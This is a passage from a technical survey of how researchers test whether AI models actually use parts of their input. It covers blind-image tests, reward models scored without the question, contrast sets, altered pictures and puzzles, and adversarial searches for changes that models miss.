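This looks hard to reconcile with *Mirage*, where models kept most of their accuracy on public benchmarks. The two studies used different questions and grading, but they also tested very different models. Singla and colleagues ran the blind test only on six open models, the largest with 11 billion parameters. They conclude that the questions cannot be answered from the text, but they have shown this only for those models. A larger model with more medical or historical knowledge might answer many more of the questions. Researchers therefore have to measure a benchmark's blind accuracy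 again for each new model.

A model can also get a low blind score by correctly replying that it has received no picture, which the benchmark marks as wrong. A model that always does this scores zero, even on questions it could easily have guessed. Testers should therefore report both blind accuracy and how often the model declined to answer.

A model that needs the picture may still not use the part that matters. Lan and colleagues asked open models whether a named object was in a picture. Accuracy fell to near chance without the image, so by that measure the models depend on vision. The researchers then used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one and repeated the question. Six models still said the original object was there 27–63% of the time. A model can make this mistake by relying on the rest of the scene, for instance by expecting a glove on a baseball field.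 Removing the whole picture removes both the glove and the scene, so it can't show which one the model was using.

Blacking out only the object is more precise but harder to interpret. When Lan and colleagues did this, seven models answered "yes" for 67–94% of the pictures in the same benchmark. A black patch in the shape of a glove is still some evidence of a glove, so some of those answers may be reasonable. When they blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, which hides its outline, the range fell to 44–84%. Pairs of pictures with different correct answers avoid this ambiguity.

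### Reward models without the question

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose the best of several answers. Whether an answer is good depends on the question, so a reward model that ignored the question would be badly flawed.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave reward models worked solutions to maths problems without the questions. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The chosen solutions were correct 66.5% of the time with the questions and 66.1% without them, averaged across four benchmarks.

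The drop looks negligible partly because the language model already solved 64.4% of these problems without any selection. The reward model added 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 without it, so it lost about a fifth of its benefit. With only 4 solutions to choose from, it lost half. For a much weaker language model, one reward model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. The reward models still generally kept most of their benefit without the question.

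Xu and colleagues also paired each set of solutions with the wrong question. This lowered accuracy, which shows that the reward models were not ignoring the question, and it lowered accuracy more than deleting the question did. With the weaker language model, accuracy fell from 35.2% to 24.0%, slightly below the 24.8% that the language model achieved without selection. Changing only the numbers in the question also moved the scores more than deleting it did, especially on primary-school problems.

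These reward models clearly use the question when they have it. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and makes the goal clear, so deleting the question removes little information, whereas a wrong question contradicts the solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that understanding the question plays a smaller part in reward models than people assume, but their swaps are evidence against the strongest reading of that conclusion, which is that the models ignore the question. Deleting the question showed that the solution was mostly sufficient, so the swaps were needed to show whether the question had an effect.

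*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) later found similar evidence in six reward models that rate how helpful a reply is. Pairing a reply with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.65 standard deviations on average. When a reply was scored with its own prompt and four wrong ones, its own prompt gave the highest score 88–99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The drop was smaller, at 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, when the wrong prompt asked for something related, so part of the drop with random prompts may come from the change of topic.

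They also replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond.", which comes close to deleting it. With the original prompts, the correlation between a reward model's average score for the replies to a prompt and people's average rating was 0.40 to 0.58. With the generic instruction, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. So these models depend heavily on the prompt when comparing replies to different prompts. The study tested reward models on general helpfulness and not on maths solutions, so it doesn't show that they have improved since 2025.

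### Training a model without the input

A tester can also remove part of the input before training. The resulting model cannot learn from that part, so its score shows how well a model can do on that benchmark using only the rest of the input.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of such a model with both inputs and another with the images alone. On 24 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, the version with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the version without them 44.6%. With 50 trials per task, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +7 points if the trials were independent, so the instructions may have helped by several points or not at all.

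The robot could do without instructions because each scene suggested its own task. A can next to an open drawer almost always meant that the robot should put the can in the drawer and close it. Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on how much the instruction can contribute:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share beyond what the scene v provides. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If every scene has only one possible task, both sides are zero, and the model can fit the training data without learning what the instructions mean.

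The results on LIBERO, another set of simulated robot tasks, fit this explanation:

| Part of LIBERO | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene has a single task. In the Goal part, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do.

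These experiments support the claim that many benchmarks would not reveal whether a model ignores language. Lian and colleagues argue more broadly that standard models often do ignore it, but the model with instructions succeeded on 97.4% of the Goal tasks, which it could not have done without using them. To find out whether it also uses instructions in scenes that suggest a single task, researchers would have to alter the instructions.

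LangForce trains the model on the difference between the two versions, rewarding it when its actions make the instruction easier to infer than the scene alone does. This raised the success rate from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks unlike the training data. The version trained without instructions almost never succeeded on SimplerEnv. LangForce also recommends collecting more data in which one scene allows several tasks, which would remove the cause of the problem.

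Driving researchers ran into the same problem in 2023, when they often judged a planner by how closely its path for the next few seconds matched a human driver's in nuScenes, a collection of recorded trips. Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, gave a small network the car's recent motion and a simple command such as "turn left", but no camera images. By that measure, it did about as well as planners that used cameras. A car usually continues much as it was going, so its recent motion predicts the next few seconds well. This fits driving-game measurements, made by other researchers and reproduced by de Haan and colleagues, in which access to the car's past positions improved predictions but led to more collisions.

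Researchers have since moved towards tests in which a planner drives in a simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next. NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, still uses recorded scenes but scores a planned path on measures such as collisions and progress. It also leaves out most scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction.

A model trained without an input may still use that input later. Ye and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL further training on geometry problems with diagrams, rewarding correct answers. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a plain grey image or left it out. They then tested each model with and without the diagrams:

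| Further training | Accuracy with diagrams | Accuracy without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| With diagrams | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| With grey images | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| With no images | 31.2% | 11.2% |

Training without diagrams produced more than half of the improvement, but only when the model had the diagrams at test time, so it had not learned to do without them. It had probably improved at some other part of the task, such as using what it already saw or giving answers in a usable form, though the gain persisted on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. In a larger model, training with grey images produced 78% of the improvement.

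A rise in a visual benchmark score after training with images is therefore weak evidence that the model's visual perception has improved. Ye and colleagues got a different result when they built a task that is impossible without the picture. The model had to find, for example, the lowest point in a plot and give its x-coordinate. Training with the plots raised accuracy from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training with grey images for 30 steps produced almost no gain. Removing the plots at test time reduced accuracy to zero.

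Training with ordinary pictures can weaken a visual skill while the benchmark score rises. In two longer training runs on the geometry problems, all with real diagrams, accuracy on the problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. In the same runs, the model's accuracy at finding a named point in paired plots fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

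## Paired questions and pictures whose correct answers differ

To find out which part of a picture a model uses, a tester can ask the same question about two pictures that differ in one respect and have different correct answers, or keep the picture and change a word in the question. Removing the whole picture cannot show which part the model uses. Somebody has to make each pair and work out both answers.

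Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that the experts who build a test set do this work themselves. They take an item from the test set and make a few small changes to it, most of which alter the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model gets credit only if it answers every item in the set correctly. *Consistency* is the share of sets for which it does so:

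consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ ∏ 1[f(x) = o(x)]

N is the number of sets, and the product runs over every input x in set i. As before, f(x) is the model's output and o(x) is the correct one. The bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so one wrong answer makes the set's product zero.

In one contrast set, the model sees two photographs and must judge whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence, which is true, describes two similar chow dogs face to face in one photograph. Three edits make it false by changing the dogs to cats, two dogs to three, or similar colours to different ones. A fourth edit makes it false by replacing a photograph instead. A model that always outputs "false" gets four of the five items right, so its accuracy is 80% and its consistency is zero. In general, with k items per set and an accuracy of a, consistency can be as high as a or as low as 1 − k(1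 − a), or zero if that is negative.

Scattered errors can lower consistency even when a model doesn't ignore the edits. On this true-or-false task, the model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items. Its consistency, the share of sets it got entirely right, was 30.1%. With about three items per set, errors scattered at random would have left about 27% of the sets entirely right, so the low consistency is little evidence that LXMERT missed the changes.

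A grammar test in the same study gives much stronger evidence. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong with "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they belong with "spaghetti". A parser, a program that works out such links, was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its errors on the two sentences had been independent, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs. It therefore got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of pairs, as it would if it usually chose the same link both times. The parser had scored 95.7% on a standard grammar test.

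These systems are now of historical interest, but comparing consistency with the level expected from random errors works for any model.

An edit might also make an item harder for people as well as models. Gardner and colleagues checked this by taking four of the tests themselves, each answering only items that others had written. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points.

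Gardner and colleagues wrote the edits by hand because a program that can reliably edit an example to change its correct answer must already be able to do the task. Most edits took one to three minutes. They also avoided using a model's mistakes to choose edits, because that would have tailored the test to that model. However, experts test only what they think of, so if they edit only names and dates, they won't discover that a model ignores the word "unless". Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it succeeds.

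### Which CheckList tests can find a missing dependency

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) published CheckList, a method and free software for testing language systems, in the same year. Their paper is also called *Beyond Accuracy*, but it is unrelated to the 2026 paper on clinical questions. CheckList has three types of test:

| Type of test | What the tester provides | What happens if the model ignores the feature |
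|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple inputs with known answers | It fails if the answer depends on the feature |
| Invariance | An answer-preserving edit | It passes |
| Directional expectation | An edit and the expected direction of change | It may pass or fail, depending on the rule for failure |

Invariance tests detect only spurious dependencies, and some directional tests also fail to detect missing ones. In one directional test, the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline and counts a failure only if the system's rating becomes more positive by over 0.1, so a system that ignored the insult would pass.

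A stricter directional test uses pairs of questions that a system must classify as duplicates or not. The tester starts with two questions about what India thinks of Donald Trump, changes the name in one to John Green, and requires the answer "not duplicates". Two language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, failed 35% and 30% of these tests.

Minimum functionality tests can also expose a missing dependency, although they don't need pairs. Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged 98–100% of sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", but only 3–15% of short sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives. The services probably missed the negation, but the two groups also differ in length and wording. A tester could check this by running each negated sentence again without its negation.

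### Two pictures for one question

Several years earlier, people made such pairs for *Yin and Yang* (2015) by altering clip-art scenes to reverse the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. In the original test set, about 93% of the scenes had no counterpart with the opposite answer, so a model could score well by learning which answer usually went with which question. Adding the altered scenes reduced that share to about 20%. The remaining scenes lacked counterparts partly because the available clip art could not show every reversed scene.

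*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) extended the method to photographs, pairing each question with two similar photographs that have different correct answers. One model gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs, so at least one answer was wrong in each of those pairs. It changed its answer in the other 40.1%, but got both answers right in only 13.5% of all pairs.

Training on the balanced pairs reduced the share of identical answers by 10.5 points, to 49.4%, but raised the share of fully correct pairs by only 4.2 points, to 17.7%. Counting only changed answers would have overestimated the improvement. Even similar photographs differ in many small ways, so a correct change in the answer does not show which difference the model used.

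### The usual number of legs

Image-editing models have since made it practical to change one detail of a picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used such models to add a leg to animals and change the logos on cars and shoes, and used code to alter flags, chessboards and other diagrams. People checked every picture. The questions were neutral, such as how many legs an animal has.

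Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17% across seven kinds of picture and only 2% for animals with an extra leg. About 76% of their answers matched what is normally true, such as four legs for a dog or three stripes for an Adidas logo. Vo and colleagues call this share the *bias rate*. They found similar results for GPT-5 and Grok-4.

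In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) made altered pictures of objects, clothing and brain scans. In the scans, they replaced the tumour with the same tumour from a different type of scan, so its contrast no longer matched the surrounding tissue. Their main prompts stated the usual fact before asking about the picture, which pushes a model towards the usual answer.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each showing an object once with its normal number of some part and once with an unusual number, such as a rabbit with four ears.

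| Study | Models | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Usual answer given for altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |

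The higher scores in 2026 don't show that models have improved, because the pictures and questions differ. GPT-5 did about as badly as the older models on the first set of pictures but scored 46.7% on the second.

Anthropic's Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy of the 16 models on unaltered pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these comparisons, so the models had to answer at once. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average, but the gain might not be as small for Sonnet 5.

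Other forms of help also had limited effects. Warning the 16 models that some pictures were altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised average accuracy to 53.8%. When Sun and colleagues showed the original and altered pictures side by side, GPT-5 gained 7.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points from a magnified view of the altered part, but this view did little for most open models and made some worse.

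### Miscounting or not looking

A wrong answer about an altered picture may come from poor counting rather than from ignoring the change. High accuracy on the unaltered picture doesn't rule this out, because a model can know that dogs have four legs without counting the legs in the picture. In *CounterCount*, for example, accuracy on unaltered pictures did not decline as the number of parts grew, but accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more.

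The bias rate is meant to separate miscounting from reliance on prior knowledge, but it does so imperfectly. If a model misses one leg while counting the legs of a five-legged dog, it answers "four", which is also the usual number. Every animal in the study by Vo and colleagues had one extra leg, so undercounting by one could be mistaken for reliance on prior knowledge.

Pictures with missing parts provide better evidence. Three legs on a dog should be easier to count than five, yet Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed and only 22–36% of those with parts added. Poor counting alone would not produce that pattern. But a model that recognised a dog and gave the usual number would miss both kinds of change, so the extra parts must have had some effect on the answers.

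Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures, which made the subjects harder to recognise. The share of usual answers fell by 40.6 points, from 75.7% to 35.1%. Accuracy rose by 21.1 points, to 38.1%, and other wrong answers rose by about 19.5 points, to 26.7%. So when the models stopped giving the usual number, they were still wrong almost half the time. The models relied on prior knowledge and also miscounted, and fixing only the first fault would not have been enough.

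Failure to detect the extra leg is not the main reason the models miscount legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that processes the image before it reaches the language model. The classifier reached 95% accuracy, so that output contained information about the extra leg, even though the complete models almost never reported it.

### Famous puzzles with a new answer

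A model can also rely on memory when it reads text. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle asks whether they can all become the same colour. The answer is no, and proving this takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

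To check whether the models could solve the easier problems at all, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting but the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival.

| Model | Famous puzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (subset of 64) | Reworded unpuzzles (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
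| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models that took the reworded test did better on it than on the same problems in their familiar wording. The difference for o3 was only about three puzzles, and on this subset it scored at least as high on the unpuzzles as on the famous versions (73%).

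Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% of the 64 unpuzzles wrong in their familiar wording and 34% wrong after the rewording, which suggests that the familiar wording caused only about a quarter of its errors. Its written solutions suggest that memory caused a larger share, since 20 of its roughly 36 wrong answers to the full set of 97 came with a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle. The two estimates may differ because rewording does not fully hide a puzzle. A model might still recognise the chameleon puzzle when it is about football fans and recite the old solution, and the comparison would then count an error caused by memory as a lack of skill.

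A model can also answer correctly despite the fault. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes" but did not notice that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. It repeated the method of the original proof, found that the proof no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour must be possible. That conclusion does not follow, but a tester who checked only the final answer would have missed the error.

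Some newer models still get altered puzzles wrong. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, each with and without reasoning. One of the test problems is a version of the Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another with no car behind it, and the contestant should then switch to the remaining door.

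In the new version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants the one worth a fortune. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. This sheep is the ordinary one. The host had to reveal it if the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, but had only a 50% chance of doing so if that door hides the car. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, and the contestant should not switch.

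Several models answered "switch". They may have recalled the famous answer, but this version changes much more than a word or two and is itself hard. With only three possible answers, a model that guessed would also choose "switch" fairly often.

Across all the tests, the models averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive exercises, at 84%. The two sets are not matched, so the gap does not measure how often models ignore a change. Avena and colleagues also disguised several classic paradoxes, and scores fell by over 20% on average. Most of these edits did not change the correct answer, so the drop mainly shows that the models depended on familiar wording.

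### When the altered version is familiar too

These tests work because models have seen the famous original puzzle many times in training. This makes the test stricter, since a model may recall the original answer, which is wrong after the edit. If the altered version is also in the training data, the test becomes easier, because a model can recall both answers and pass without working out what the change means.

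The chameleon unpuzzle has been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on it. A high score from a new model is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on pairs written after the model was trained. Rewriting old problems only partly protects against this, because some of the stronger models that Avena and colleagues tested recognised disguised problems and named the originals.

Pictures, too, may be in the models' training data, as Sun and colleagues warn about their photographs from the web. Generating new pictures avoids this but can introduce the bias being tested. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four, so people still have to check the pictures.

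### People fail on some of the same changes

Testing people on the same pairs helps show whether a failure is peculiar to models. People scored 98.9% on the unaltered pictures in *CounterCount* and 97.5% on the altered ones, so they don't share the models' failure there. Those scores use the majority vote of 25 people who each saw the picture for a few seconds, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse. People working under a time limit scored about 45–96% on Vo and colleagues' pictures, which suggests that some were hard for people too.

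People do much worse on some altered texts. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one scenario, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. In the altered version, which differs by one word, the soup is on the table, so it should get colder. Both people and models did well on the first version and often failed the second. By the definitions used here, they were undersensitive to the soup's location.

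Participants were right 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemma-4-12B, whose errors were most like theirs, scored 61%. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, and their errors were less like people's. In a second group of 70 participants, people who got a problem wrong tended to miss it again when they saw it later, so inattention does not fully explain the errors.

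*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) also compares people with models, using riddles edited to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday, and the reader has to explain how that is possible. The literal answer is correct, but the familiar form encourages readers to look for a clever one.

Agreement between people and models can also be a sign that the question is flawed. In a follow-up, Studdiford and Lupyan used a story with coffee on the table, and 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder when Ali turned on the stove. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% did. The edit preserves the official answer, so the result counts as a spurious dependency. But when almost everybody rejects that answer, they may be reading the story differently. A reader could reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew.

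## Searching automatically for changes the model misses

Writing counterfactual pairs by hand is slow, and people who write contrast sets test only the changes they think of. A computer can try thousands of edits and keep those that don't change the model's output. If one of these edits changes the correct answer, the model has made an error, but the computer usually can't tell whether the correct answer has changed.

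### Changing a picture while the output stays fixed

Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the term *invariance-based adversarial example* for an altered version, x*, of an input x when the model is undersensitive to the change. They also use the term for the stricter case where x and x* produce identical scores for every possible answer, not just the same final answer.

An ordinary image classifier discards information at every stage, so nobody can run it backwards from an answer to a picture. Jacobsen and colleagues built one that discards nothing until the last step. It turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers. The first 1,000 are its scores for the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the rest play no part in the answer. The search then takes three steps:

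1. Run picture A through the network and keep its 1,000 scores.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep all the other numbers.
3. Combine the two and run the network backwards to produce a new picture.

The new picture looks like B but gets exactly the same probabilities as A in all 1,000 categories. The network's error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of common classifiers of the time, so poor accuracy does not explain the result. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the same fault in an ordinary classifier, ResNet-152, by adjusting pictures until the classifier's scores for them roughly matched its scores for a different picture.

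Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, made the search practical for ordinary classifiers. In one example they turned a photograph of a goose into a Scottish terrier. At each step they computed the gradient g, the direction in pixel space that changes the classifier's error on "goose" fastest. They took the difference Δx between the terrier photograph and the current picture, removed the part that lay along g, and moved a fraction η of the way along what was left:

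step = η(Δx − g(Δx·g)/‖g‖²)

A small extra adjustment made up for any lost confidence, and the search stopped if confidence fell too far. The final picture clearly showed a terrier, but the classifier was still almost certain that it was a goose. The search worked for nearly every pair of pictures, judging by measures of image similarity, though nobody labelled the results.

This is weaker evidence of a missing dependency than it seems. The final picture is almost identical to the original terrier photograph, so if the classifier labels that photograph correctly, a nearly invisible change has made it switch to "goose", which is oversensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same picture can illustrate either fault, depending on which original the tester compares it with. A classifier that can tell ordinary geese from ordinary terriers is not ignoring what distinguishes them,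 even if a search can find pictures where those differences don't determine its answer.

Tramèr and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by requiring the change to satisfy ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, for a chosen distance measure and limit ε. They also require that people can still recognise the altered picture as belonging to some category. Without the size limit, any ordinary mistake would qualify. For example, an 8 that a classifier misreads as a 3 would count as an altered version of every 3 in the collection.

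### How training can cause missed changes

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the fault partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which rewards a classifier for giving the correct label a high probability. Once one feature predicts the label well, learning others does little to reduce the loss. To demonstrate this, they trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, adding to each picture one pixel whose position revealed the digit. The network made no errors in training, but after they removed the pixel it got 57.1% of test pictures wrong because it had learned too little about the digits' shapes.

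Their remedy uses the numbers that the classifier does not use for its answer. Let z_s be the scores and z_n the unused numbers. Because the network loses no information, what the picture x reveals about the label y splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

They trained a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, and trained the network to make that prediction impossible. If the first term falls to zero, all the information about the label must be in the scores. In the test with the missing pixel, this training reduced the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where background textures revealed the digit, the error rate fell only from 73.7% to 60.0%.

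Tramèr and colleagues explain why training a classifier for stability can also make it miss changes. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to a picture that gives it a different correct label. Some harmless changes, such as moving a digit slightly to one side, are larger than ε* when measured pixel by pixel. A classifier trained to be stable only up to ε* may still react to the harmless shift, while one trained to be stable beyond ε* must keep its old answer on a picture that now shows something else. No limit avoids both faults unless the distance measure agrees with human judgement. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same distance as random noise that people can hardly see.

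To test this, they wrote a program that takes a digit and finds the most similar training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It copies some or all of the differences into the original. The program doesn't use the classifiers being tested, so the same edits can be used to compare them fairly. One of the researchers also edited pictures by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 pictures each, half of them unedited. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the picture chose the same new digit.

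| Type of edit | Edits that changed the digit people saw |
|---|---|
| A few pixels, by program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

An ordinary classifier agreed with people on 80% of the images in which changes to a few pixels had altered the digit, while five classifiers built for stability agreed on 27–58%. For the program's edits of up to 0.4, the ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time and those built for stability 8–27%.

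The success rates also explain the results for the classifier with a mathematical guarantee of stability. A classifier that never changed its answer would agree with people only where an edit had failed, which is about 63% of the program's edits and 12% of those made by hand. The classifier with the guarantee agreed with people on 63% and 12% (the paper's introduction gives 60% for the first figure). The gap between its two scores therefore reflects the quality of the edits, and the classifier was about equally insensitive to both kinds.

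Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary tests because tidy data contain features that are both predictive and very stable. The number of bright pixels, for instance, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, but it isn't what makes the digit an 8. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem, but classifiers trained for stability against large changes still missed more real changes than an ordinary classifier.

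The evidence from photographs is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended each original photograph with two of the altered pictures they had found and measured each classifier's average confidence in the original label. Training for stability raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 in ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 in DeiT-S. Many of these blends have no clear correct label, so high confidence is not always an error.

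In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had people check whether altered photographs still fitted their labels. They took 2,629 small photographs that their most stable classifier got wrong after an automatic attack, which was supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. Three members of the team and GPT-4 judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those 727, most of the people gave the same new answer as the classifier. The standard benchmark counts these as oversensitivity, although the classifier arguably responded to a real change. A developer who trains the classifier to keep the old labels in such cases teaches it to ignore real changes. The share of invalid photographs is a rough estimate because the only human judges were three team members.

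The same trade-off appears in text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained language models to keep their answers when words were replaced with synonyms, then replaced single words with their opposites. In one example, BERT treated "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a question about the difference. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the training reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36% to 11%, but raised that of opposite-word attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the success rate of opposite-word attacks rose from 56% to 67%.

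To fix this, they trained the model to represent a sentence and its synonym version similarly, and a sentence and its opposite-word version differently. This lowered the success rate of opposite-word attacks on BERT to about 35% without reducing ordinary accuracy. Synonym attacks then succeeded about 26% of the time, so the new training kept only part of the stability that the one-sided training had achieved.

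Both kinds of attack include invalid edits. If a speaker mentions the great weather and then suggests going out, changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether the speaker recommends going outdoors. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that 96–99% of the synonym attacks they analysed changed the meaning of the text, in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Chen, Ji and Evans cite earlier human evaluations that reached the opposite conclusion. A synonym swap can change the meaning without changing the correct label, but if many swaps do change the label, training a model to ignore them would directly cause undersensitivity.

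### Swapping names and words in questions

Welbl and colleagues searched for changes that BERT misses when it answers questions about a paragraph. They had trained it on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions whose answers aren't in the paragraph, so it could respond "no answer". In the questions, they replaced names with others of the same type, such as one country with another, or words with others of the same part of speech. For example, they replaced "the United States" with "Tuvalu" in "When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?", and the paragraph didn't contain the answer to the new question.

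They used *beam search*, which follows only the most promising edits:

1. Try replacements in the question, drawing up to a set number of alternatives at random.
2. Stop if the model now gives its original answer a higher probability than before.
3. Otherwise, keep the five edited questions that give that answer the highest probability, and make another replacement in each.
4. Repeat up to a set number of rounds.

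With 256 alternatives and six rounds, the search runs the model at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 times per question.

The second step requires P(a | x′) > P(a | x), where a is the original answer, x the original question and x′ the edited one. This is stricter than necessary, because it would also be an error for the model to keep its answer at a lower probability. But it gives striking examples. BERT was 98% confident that Fort Caroline became San Mateo after a Spanish attack, and 99% confident of the same answer after an edit made the question unanswerable.

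When the search replaced words, it succeeded for over 60% of questions with 32 alternatives and one round, and for up to 95% with a larger budget. When it replaced names, it succeeded for 34% with the small budget and 55% with 256 alternatives.

They then inspected 100 successful edits of each kind:

| Result of the edit | Words replaced | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: a different answer or no answer is correct | 51% | 84% |
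| The question makes no sense | 24% | 5% |
| The correct answer is the same | 15% | 5% |
| The grammar is wrong | 10% | 6% |

If these shares held for all the successes, the searches found valid failures for about 48% of questions by replacing words (51% of 95%) and 46% by replacing names (84% of 55%). The two methods would then be almost equally effective. The true figures may be higher, because each search stopped at its first success, even if that edit was invalid, and might have found a valid one later.

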